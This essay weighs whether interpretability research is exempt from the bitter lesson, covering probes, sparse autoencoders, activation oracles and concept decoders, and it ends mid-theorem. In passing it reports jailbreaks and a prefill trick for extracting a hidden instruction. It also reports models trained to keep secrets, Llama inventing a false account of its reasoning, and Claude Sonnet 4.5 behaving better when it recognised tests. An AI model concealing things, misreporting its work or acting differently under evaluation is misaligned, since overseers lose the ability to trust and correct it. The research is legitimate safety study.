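# Whether the demand for human-comprehensible explanations exempts interpretability from the bitter lesson

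## The bitter lesson and what interpretability asks for

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject in the long run. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on reinforcement learning, named it in 2019. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the learned programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. Developers design how a network is trained, but they do not write the procedures it learns and mostly do not understand them.

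Much interpretability research looks like the work Sutton warned against. People pick out parts of a network, guess what they do, and describe the result in their own words. Some researchers conclude that trained models should take over this work, much as learned systems took over speech recognition. Others hold that interpretability is exempt because an explanation has to use concepts that people have, and computation alone does not supply those.

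### Sutton's cases

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) observes that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers have worked as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were fixed, adding their own knowledge of the domain would be nearly the only way to get better results. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, and the added knowledge then complicates the method and makes it harder to run at scale. Sutton names two families of methods that keep improving as computation grows: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system to fit data or experience.

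In computer chess, most researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game's special structure. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied instead on massive, deep search, and the researchers whose methods had lost complained that people didn't play that way. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but the programs that succeeded combined search with self-play, learning to estimate how good a position is by playing against themselves. Econlib's 2026 rereading of Sutton recounts that AlphaZero then learned both games without human openings or strategy and surpassed the systems that used them.

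The speech case comes from a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and estimate that chain statistically. The statistical entrants used much more computation and won. Rogers (2026), in slides on the lesson, quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's remark that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. In computer vision, early methods searched for edges, generalised cylinders (simple solids that stand for the parts of an object) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small image patches). Neural networks replaced all of these, keeping only convolution, which applies one small filter across the whole image, and certain invariances.

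Chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all had clear measures of success. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, an essay on the limits of Sutton's argument, points out that victory in chess and Go is clear, that speech can be matched directly to written text, and that people can easily annotate most images. Researchers could therefore compare a hand-built system with a learned one without asking whether anyone understood either. The essay also questions how well chess supports Sutton's argument. Stockfish, for years the top chess program, overtook its learned rival Leela after Stockfish's developers trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest and placed it inside an efficient conventional search. This counts against the idea that more computation is always the best way to improve a system, but it gives little support to hand-written knowledge, because the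 small learned network made up for a human-designed evaluation of positions that had been holding Stockfish back.

### A claim about methods and a claim about minds

Sutton draws two lessons from this history. The better-known one is that search and learning work best. The other is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and should build in only the methods that can find and capture such complexity.

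The two claims have very different consequences for interpretability. If only the claim about methods holds, the field should change how it produces explanations. If the claim about minds also holds, and extends to trained networks, there may be no explanation simple enough for a person to read, whether people or machines search for it. The exemption claim does not help in that case, because forcing an irreducibly complex computation into familiar concepts would produce a readable but false account. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes a recent version of this argument. It says that scientists cannot easily reduce complex systems to simple mechanisms, and cites more than a decade of research as a sign that the attempt may fail in practice.

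Still, Sutton was advising people who build agents, and applying his advice to interpretability takes more argument than it seems to. Even if a vision system works better without a hand-written theory of objects, people may still be able to describe, at least roughly, what it has learned about objects. Sutton also grants that good methods find approximations to the world's complexity.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considers the more general worry that as a system grows, faithful explanations of it become too long to be useful. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. The comparison is fair when it comes to access, since a researcher can read every number in a network and rerun it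 at will. It is weaker when it comes to the length of explanations, because a system that can be inspected completely may still have no short description.

### What an explanation of a network contains

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for a given input, such as a photograph, is called an activation, and each position in the list corresponds to one neuron.

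*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars. The weights leading into the neuron show that it fires when the previous layers have detected wheels at the bottom of the part of the image it covers and car windows at the top. This is already a small explanation, because it names a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, and traces how the network computes that feature from simpler ones.

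But one layer later, the network spreads "car" over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call the spreading "superposition" and suggest that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. Superposition makes the network harder to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the analyst has to untangle 25 connections between meanings, although the network has only one connection between the neurons.

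Researchers therefore often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of neurons. For example, a toy layer with two neurons might represent "car" by activating them in the ratio 3 to 4. The activation (3, 4) would be a strong car signal and (0.3, 0.4) a weak one, although neither neuron alone means "car".

Two common tools for finding directions differ in where the concept comes from. One is the probe, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines as a classifier trained to predict a concept from another model's activations. To find a direction for cars, someone labels photographs by whether they contain a car, then fits a direction w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive when x is the activation for a car photograph and negative otherwise. The person has to think of cars beforehand. The probe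 may also detect something that only correlates with cars. If every car in the collection stands on a road, a direction for roads will score just as well.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the dictionary's directions and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Writing x̂ for the sum on the right, a common form of the training minimises

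‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many items at once, with λ setting the balance. Nobody programs the concept of a car into the SAE. But a person or another model must then look at the inputs that activate an item and name it, and people chose sparsity as a stand-in for readability. Sharkey and colleagues report signs that sparsity becomes a poor stand-in when it is optimised hard enough. An SAE is thus partly learned and partly hand-built, so neither side of the dispute can easily use it as evidence.

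Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Plausibility is no guide to faithfulness, because researchers who look at the inputs that most strongly activate a direction can often find a convincing story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, as Sharkey and colleagues note. Intervening on the model is a better test. If "wheels below, windows above" is faithful, cutting the weights from the wheel detectors should make the neuron respond less to cars. For SAEs, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the model's performance worsens. Doing this in OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million items raised the language-modelling loss to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so the dictionary had evidently missed much of what the model uses.

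Hand-built analysis is interpretability in which researchers choose the units, the steps and the form of the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking a network into parts, describing each part, and testing the descriptions. This work is slow when done carefully. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, and they give seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They drew synthetic curves, rotated images to see which neurons started firing as others stopped, and set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand.

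### Better models are a different goal

Sutton's lesson also comes up in a related dispute over whether interpretability helps build better models. Critics object that any improvement based on insight into a network will be customised engineering that scaling will make obsolete.

Potts denies that such improvements have to be customised. The main example is positional encoding, which transformers (the type of network behind language models) use to keep track of word order. Researchers studied the representations that transformers learned, identified the limits of absolute encodings, and devised schemes that scaled better and helped make very long inputs possible. Scaling up the old encodings would not have achieved this, and nobody had to build in any knowledge of language. The example is a good one, but Potts counts it as interpretability only "in a broad sense", which would also cover almost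 any careful diagnosis of a network.

The interpretability company Goodfire makes a more ambitious case. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it announced a programme called intentional design along with a $150 million funding round in early 2026. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains the idea with a text that does basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Training on the text produces a gradient, the change in the weights that would make the model fit the text better. Using SAE features, Goodfire splits this change into labelled parts, including mathematics, pirate speech and accidents of the passage, such as sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the mathematics and drop the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the model learns another way to express the same thing,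 but Goodfire says that other algorithms do work. In related work on hallucinations, it used a probe on a frozen copy of a model to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, and reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training.

Goodfire rejects the suggestion that intentional design amounts to writing networks by hand or baking in human heuristics. It says it is on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson" because it puts more computation into backpropagation, the general procedure that computes gradients. That seems a reasonable reply to the charge of customised engineering, but it doesn't support the exemption claim. Goodfire measures success by whether interpretability tools make training produce the desired results, which can happen without any person understanding anything. Goodfire imagines, for example, a language model with a written constitution deciding, input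 by input, what another model should learn. Intentional design could therefore succeed without improving human understanding, or fail for reasons unrelated to it.

### The argument for applying the lesson

Where the goal is an explanation for people, the case for following Sutton has this form:

1. Methods that lean on researchers' knowledge of a domain help at first and then plateau, and methods that scale with computation overtake them.
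2. Hand-built analysis leans on researchers' knowledge, since people choose its units, its steps and the form of its results.
3. Hand-built analysis takes more human labour as networks grow, while computation gets cheaper.
4. Interpretability includes tasks whose outcomes a computer can check, so a system can learn to do them from data.
5. Therefore trained systems will overtake hand-built analysis at explaining networks.

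The argument depends most on the fourth premise. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) presents a trained interpreter, which is a model that learns to describe or answer questions about another model's activations. The paper defends the premise directly, arguing that interpretability tasks often have verifiable outcomes and that these create natural training signals. For example, researchers can ask a system to predict what a model will do from the model's activations, then run the model to check the prediction.

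A few years earlier, the field had no agreed way to score its work. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a split between researchers who wanted benchmarks and researchers who wanted user studies, while they favoured falsifiable claims about small circuits. Of these three approaches, only user studies make the score depend on a human reader. This exposes a gap in the argument, because the fourth premise is about tasks such as prediction and the conclusion is about explanation. A system might predict a network's behaviour very well using an account that nobody can follow.

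### The exemption claim

The exemption claim starts from that gap:

1. In Sutton's cases the score refers to no reader. A won game of chess is won whether or not anyone can follow the moves.
2. An explanation succeeds only if someone understands it.
3. People understand an explanation only if it fits their ontology, the set of concepts in which they divide up the world, or uses concepts that they can learn.
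4. Computation spent on a score that refers to no reader does not pick out those concepts.
5. Therefore computation alone will not produce successful explanations, and interpretability escapes the lesson.

The opening premise is true of chess and Go but only half true of speech and vision. A transcript is correct when it contains the words that a human listener hears, and a photograph counts as a picture of a car because a person labelled it that way. Scoring in both fields depended on human concepts, and learned methods still won. Dependence on human concepts is therefore not enough to exempt a field from the bitter lesson.

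Something else would have to set explanations apart, most likely a shortage of correct examples. People can transcribe thousands of hours of speech, but they have no comparable stock of explanations of large networks that they know to be true. Checking whether a given reader has understood an explanation also takes a lot of time and effort.

The premises may well imply that computation alone will not produce successful explanations. But this exempts interpretability from the bitter lesson only if the lesson is that computation alone is enough, and people read Sutton differently on this point. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), Rogers distinguishes a soft reading, on which approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation, from a hard reading, on which scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language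 researchers seriously hold the hard reading.

### What people must supply

The exemption claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, people must supply something, such as examples, a goal, or a judgement about which explanations are clear. In the strong version, people must do the analysis by hand. The weak version contradicts only the hard reading of Sutton, while the strong version contradicts the soft reading as well. Only the strong version would justify continuing with hand-built analysis as networks grow.

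Something like the weak version was true of Sutton's own cases, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* within days of the essay's publication. Brooks observes that people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the image, and that people still choose the architecture, assemble the training set, and encode in its labels what they want the system to learn. He calls leaving this work out "sleight of hand". Rogers makes a similar point about language modelling. Sutton wrote about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, not the knowledge of everyone who wrote the text it trains on, and that text, unlike games of Go, does not come from a simulator.

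Brooks and Rogers offer these points as objections to Sutton. The points make the weak exemption claim true but rather ordinary. If supplying labels and goals were enough to exempt a field, image recognition would be exempt too, but learned features outperformed hand-designed ones there.

The strong version also assumes that people cannot pass on what they know about good explanations through examples, goals or feedback, and can apply it only by doing the analysis themselves. The numbered argument does not include this premise, but an example from Olah and colleagues gives it some support. They were at first confused by a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and coarse detail on the other. The description seemed simple once they had it, but they had not expected such a feature, so they could hardly have put it on a list of labels in advance. A critic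 can answer that a person can judge whether a description is good without having searched for it.

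## The case for training models to do the interpreting

If a person can judge a description without having searched for it, a machine can do the searching. Researchers who favour trained interpreters argue first that hand-built analysis takes more and more labour. *Predictive Concept Decoders* adds that unless interpretability scales with compute, people's understanding of models will fall behind what the models can do.

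### From inspecting neurons to training interpreters

Olah and colleagues inspected the neurons of InceptionV1 largely by eye. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to label neurons instead. The model receives passages that make a neuron fire strongly and writes a short description of the neuron. A second model receives only that description and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire at each word of new passages. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activity. If the label is "days of the week" but the neuron also fires on months, the second model will predict too little activity at every "March", which lowers the score.

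Researchers could now label neurons by the thousand and compare methods without a human reader, but many of the labels fitted badly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give this as one reason the field moved away from individual neurons, and one of their examples suggests a cause. A neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" to the output when a prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated label describes what makes the neuron fire and doesn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons add to the output, they found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The improvement came from changing what they examined, and it is not obvious that a larger labelling model would have found that change.

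Other researchers built agents, language models with tools, that propose hypotheses about parts of a network and run experiments to test them. *Predictive Concept Decoders* objects that these agents follow hand-designed procedures and use off-the-shelf models not trained for interpretability. That objection has weakened somewhat as off-the-shelf models have improved. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) had agents write neuron descriptions and concluded that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recommends running experiments on the network itself "at agentic scale" rather than training a second model to approximate it.

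In Sutton's terms, an agent that runs thousands of experiments is closer to search, and a trained interpreter is closer to learning. Both replace researchers' time with computation. End-to-end training goes further than agents do, because it optimises the whole interpreter for a final task without anyone having to specify the steps in between.

### Steinhardt's recipe

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers at Transluce who built Predictive Concept Decoders, calls the approach scalable end-to-end interpretability. Steinhardt offers it as an alternative to two camps. One camp wants a complete, bottom-up understanding of networks, which Steinhardt considers indirect and possibly unattainable. The other works on measurable safety problems and, in Steinhardt's view, gives too little weight to the way networks build complicated things out of simpler ones. The recipe has three steps:

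1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internal structure. It might predict the effect of an intervention, or find neurons whose removal turns a behaviour on or off.
2. Train an assistant on that task with a large amount of data. It will probably become better than any person at understanding that particular network.
3. Make what the assistant has learned available to people, either by forcing the information through a channel they can read or by making explanation part of the training objective.

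An assistant could be trained to find the neurons that control a behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as refusing medical questions, and the assistant names some neurons. A program switches those neurons off, runs the network again, and rewards the assistant according to how far refusals fall, with a penalty if unrelated behaviours change too. This training doesn't require anyone to judge an explanation. *Predictive Concept Decoders* argues that an assistant which succeeds at such a task has necessarily learned something true about the network. That seems right, but at this stage only the assistant has learned it. An engineer can use a list of 40 neurons that control refusal, but a reader learns very little from it about why the network refuses.

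The last step is meant to close that gap. Steinhardt concedes the weak exemption claim here, since people have to supply a readable channel or a reward for clarity, but denies that they have to do the analysis.

This also changes the argument for sparse features. Researchers developed SAEs largely to undo superposition. Steinhardt thinks sparse features are good because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition. If so, a sparse list is one readable format among several. It is limited, because a reader can't tell from the list "dog, man, bite" who bit whom. Steinhardt suggests richer formats, such as logical formulas, which can express how concepts relate.

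In a Predictive Concept Decoder, one network compresses activations into a short list of concepts and a second network, the decoder, uses the list to answer questions. Training therefore favours concepts that the decoder can use, and it would favour concepts that a person can use if a person took the decoder's place. People are too slow to answer millions of training questions, so Steinhardt proposes using another language model as a stand-in and rewarding the assistant for how well the stand-in does with its help.

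How well the decoder stands in for a human reader matters a great deal. *Predictive Concept Decoders* calls its own decoder a very rough proxy for a human. A decoder may learn to use concepts that no person would recognise, which would raise its score without making the explanations easier for people to understand.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to answer questions in ordinary language about activations. The basic method, LatentQA, dates from 2024, but earlier versions covered narrow subjects, such as a model's instructions or its beliefs about a user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted an interpreter that could also handle questions very unlike its training examples.

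The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will interpret, the target. A researcher runs the target on some text and records its activations at one or more tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle, consisting of the number of the layer, one placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. The placeholder is just a question mark. As the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, near the start of the network. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded one, the new activation is

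h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. Activations from different layers, SAE directions, and differences between two models' activations therefore all reach the oracle at a suitable scale. However, the oracle does not receive the signal's overall strength. In the toy layer with a direction for cars, the strong signal (3, 4) and the weak signal (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8) after the division. The loss is smaller for a real activation, which mixes many features, because their relative strengths stay the same.

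Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about instructions.** The target takes part in a conversation under an instruction to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's tone or constraints.
- **Classification.** The researchers turned seven existing labelled datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true.
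- **Predicting the context.** The oracle receives activations from a stretch of 1 to 20 tokens and has to produce up to 20 of the tokens before or after it. This needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples.

Training took little compute. It ran for 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

In the four main auditing tasks, researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) and an auditor had to discover something about it. In Taboo, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word without saying it. In User Gender, a model answers as though its user has a particular gender and denies knowing it. In Secret Side Constraint, a model follows encoded instructions and keeps them secret. In the fourth task, researchers trained models on bad advice about finance, medicine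 or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat, and the auditor had to work out what the training had changed. The oracles' own training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

On the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles beat every earlier method that uses the model's internals. They found the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best of those methods, and the hidden constraint 59% of the time, against 52%. On the bad-advice task, the oracle received the difference between the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model, and an auditing agent turned the oracle's answer into a hypothesis. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the bad advice. It scored the same with a specialised method that needed roughly 100 trial runs of tuning. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model, which may not have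 been possible, since most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

The oracle gets only 21% on Taboo. The comparison with older methods is more impressive, because those methods used pipelines of up to four steps, hand-optimised for each task, while the oracle needed one question. That is quite close to Sutton's pattern. But methods that never look inside a model also did well. On Secret Side Constraint, the best of them beat the oracle by starting a sentence with "The secret is" in the user's part of the conversation and letting the model finish it.

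Karvonen and colleagues tested whether more training data helps by starting with the untrained model and adding the three kinds of examples one at a time. They used Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, though they did not run every test on every model. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve model-test pairs and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Variety also mattered. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples for Qwen3-8B, a mixture in which 60% of the examples were context prediction did better on most measures than one without that task. Increasing the total to a million examples improved the results further.

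But the gains were uneven. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, gave them only a name, and asked the oracle about facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracle could not succeed by reconstructing the prompt, because the prompt did not contain the answer. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% to about 14% as the training mixture grew. The Claude oracle reached 35%, but its more varied training made no measurable difference. On the secret-keeping tasks, an oracle trained only on questions about instructions was already within the standard error of the best earlier methods that look inside the model. More and broader data usually helped over the fairly small range tested, but there are too few results to show how far the improvement would continue.

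The researchers warn that an oracle does not explain how the target computes anything, and that it often gives wrong answers without expressing doubt, since they did not train it to express uncertainty. They also warn that it may report its own inference as the target's. Suppose the target's activations encode several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationalities might infer "Irish" from the clues and report it as the target's conclusion. A simple probe is less likely to do this because it has little capacity for inference. Later tests of activation oracles examined this problem directly.

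### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle's answer comes with nothing to check it against. Predictive Concept Decoders first turn the activations into a readable list of concepts, then answer from that list.

The first part is the encoder. In the experiments it reads layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the activation for each token is a list a of 4,096 numbers. The encoder holds 32,768 directions, each a possible concept, and computes

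c = TopK(Wa + b)

Each row of W is one direction, and b contains an offset for each concept. TopK keeps the k highest scores, here 16 for each token, and sets the rest to zero. Another matrix turns the remaining scores into a vector the decoder can take as input. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights, and it answers a question using these vectors. All its information about the original activations comes through the 16 concepts kept for each token. The encoder has to find concepts that are useful for many questions, because it doesn't receive the question as input.

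The encoder in a Predictive Concept Decoder resembles the first half of an SAE, but it is trained to supply information that its decoder can use rather than to reconstruct the activation.

Training begins with passages of web text, each cut into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle one, and the decoder tries to predict the last. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the last piece, training minimises

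−Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, concepts)

The sum grows when the decoder gives a low probability to the actual next token. Training the encoder and decoder together pushes the encoder towards concepts that improve the predictions. This requires no human labels beyond the text itself.

The correct answer at this stage is the real continuation of the passage, which may differ from what Llama would have written. The loss therefore rewards any information about the text that helps predict that continuation, and "predicting the model's behaviour" describes the purpose of the training better than it describes the loss. Using Llama's own predictions as the target gave slightly worse results.

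The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They used 78 attributes for training and kept gender and age for testing.

The predictions improved steadily with more data. On questions about gender and age, the system did worse than LatentQA when both had little pretraining. It caught up at 36 million tokens, even though LatentQA reads the whole activation. Replacing the encoder with a ready-made SAE gave poor results, so training the encoder and decoder together evidently matters.

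Readability also improved. The researchers scored 400 randomly chosen concepts using the kind of method Bills and colleagues had introduced, and checked how well the best single concept could separate users with a given attribute from users without it. Both measures rose with more data and began to flatten past about 100 million tokens. Training still needed some manual repair. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use until the researchers added a loss term that nudges unused directions towards activations they almost match.

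When trained on fewer than 36 million tokens, the Predictive Concept Decoder had more readable concepts than SAEs trained on the same text. With more data, SAEs that used 50 concepts at a time had the more readable ones. To find out why, the researchers trained SAEs to preserve Llama's predictions rather than its activations, and the readability of these SAEs also leveled off. They suspect that prediction is too easy an objective to provide enough signal. If they are right, adding data will not fix the problem, and someone will have to design a better objective.

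The researchers used the version trained on 72 million tokens for their later tests, so it is unclear whether accuracy would have kept rising after readability stopped improving. Some of those tests do show accuracy and readability diverging. One group used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. When a request for dangerous instructions was disguised as part of a dream, the decoder identified what Llama was about to do in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. With a more convoluted jailbreak, removing the 16-concept limit at test time more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the limit had evidently kept out information that the decoder could have used.

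In another test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers that it had not memorised and gave it the answer in a hint, described as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder often revealed the hint, but it performed best when the readable channel was removed.

The channel gives people something to check. Llama often judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier work had traced this error to neurons for dates and corrected it by suppressing them, so the decoder's answers, the list of active concepts and an intervention all point to dates as the cause.

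A similar analysis of refusals is much less convincing. About half of the decoder's explanations attributed Llama's refusals of harmful requests to concern about legal liability. A concept cited as corroboration was active in 48 of 50 cases, but its label covers full stops, legal or formal contexts, responsibility and future events, so it could be active on almost any prompt.

Even a short list of concepts can be hard to understand. When Llama inferred that one user was male, the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader can guess the connection, but only by interpreting the labels.

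### Learned features against simpler methods

SAEs offer an older test of the analogy with vision and games. They learn their dictionaries from large amounts of data, so on a straightforward reading of Sutton, they should beat methods that start from a concept a person has chosen. The evidence in 2025 mostly contradicted that prediction.

AxBench, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford published that year, covers two jobs. One is to detect from a model's activations whether a concept is present in a text. The other is to steer the model, which means making it write about the concept. SAEs were not competitive at either. Among the best detectors was a very simple method, difference-in-means, which finds a direction by subtraction:

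w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that intervened on the model's activations or weights.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to perform better than an ordinary probe on data unlike its training data, because it was easier to understand, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say the team should have found this out sooner. It had been measuring how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would let people do.

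A difference-in-means direction is learned from data, as an SAE is, so these results do not show that human analysis beats learning. Unlike an SAE, the direction comes from examples labelled for the concept in question. The networks that won in computer vision also had labels, and they trained directly on the task that researchers scored. An SAE trains on reconstruction and sparsity, then has to perform a different task. Its failures therefore support Steinhardt's case for training on the final task, and they also show how much it can help to have a person choose the concept.

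Learned and hand-built methods differ by degree, since every method mixes human choices with fitting to data:

| Method | What people choose | What training determines |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built analysis | The units, the steps and the form of the explanation | Nothing beyond the network itself |
| Probe | The concept and the labelled examples | The direction that separates the examples |
| SAE | The sparsity, the size of the dictionary and the way to label items | The directions in the dictionary |
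| Activation oracle | The kinds of questions and the training examples | How to read activations and phrase answers |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | The prediction task and the limit on active concepts | The concepts and how to use them |

The comparison has since become more complicated, because SAEs may have been solving a less serious problem than researchers thought. If Tigges and colleagues are right that ordinary neurons are readable, a learned dictionary is less necessary. In the reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) highlights their finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by just 2.9% in a type of network that uses only some of its parts for each token. testingthewaters also cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to models whose architectures are secret.

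SAEs also remain useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, as the DeepMind team acknowledges. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, for example, researchers planted a concept in Llama's activations and looked for it in both dictionaries. Each usually returned at least one related item, but the SAE's items were more often directly relevant. The paper concludes that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying Llama's activations.

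### The laboratories change direction

On 1 December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. It would now work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal. The team says complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach, though it does not call it impossible. It also says the field's practical successes have come from very incomplete understanding.

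One case that influenced the team came from Anthropic, and Nanda also discusses it in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, which looked like a great improvement, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Without needing an account of the whole network, researchers found a single direction in its activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

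DeepMind's change counts against the hope of explaining a network completely by hand, but it is weaker evidence for trained interpreters. The team recommends the simplest method that works. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he calls simple and boring but effective. A probe needs very little computation, and a person has to choose what it looks for.

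Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to explain networks by breaking them into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a shift towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one translation method, the natural language autoencoder, which is trained to describe an activation well enough for a second model to rebuild it. Translation tools are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed systems, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

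This is better evidence for trained interpreters than DeepMind's change, because a laboratory that had invested heavily in mechanistic analysis now relies on learned translation every day. But the shift was partly due to urgency. Lindsey notes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents that have already happened, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems. A team under that pressure would choose whatever helps soonest, whereas Sutton's claim is about which methods win in the long run.

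## The case that compute cannot choose human concepts

The strongest form of the exemption claim is that many descriptions fit the same network equally well, but people could understand only some of them. A training score that measures only fit is the same for all of these descriptions, so more computation will not steer training towards one that people understand unless someone adds information about people. This can be true even though machines can produce readable text about networks.

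The training lacks identifiability, the property that the data and the stated assumptions single out one answer. If someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10, no amount of calculation will reveal them. One more fact, such as the difference between them, would make it possible to work them out. Defenders of the exemption can cite a theorem and several experiments in which the right description is similarly underdetermined.

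### A theorem about hidden factors

A photograph of a cup depends on a few factors, such as the cup's size, its colour and the light. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers depends on only one factor, so repainting the cup changes only one number. Researchers hoped that networks could learn disentangled representations from unlabelled pictures, because these factors affect every picture.

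Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. Their theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) whose joint density is the product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). For any such set, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

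- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

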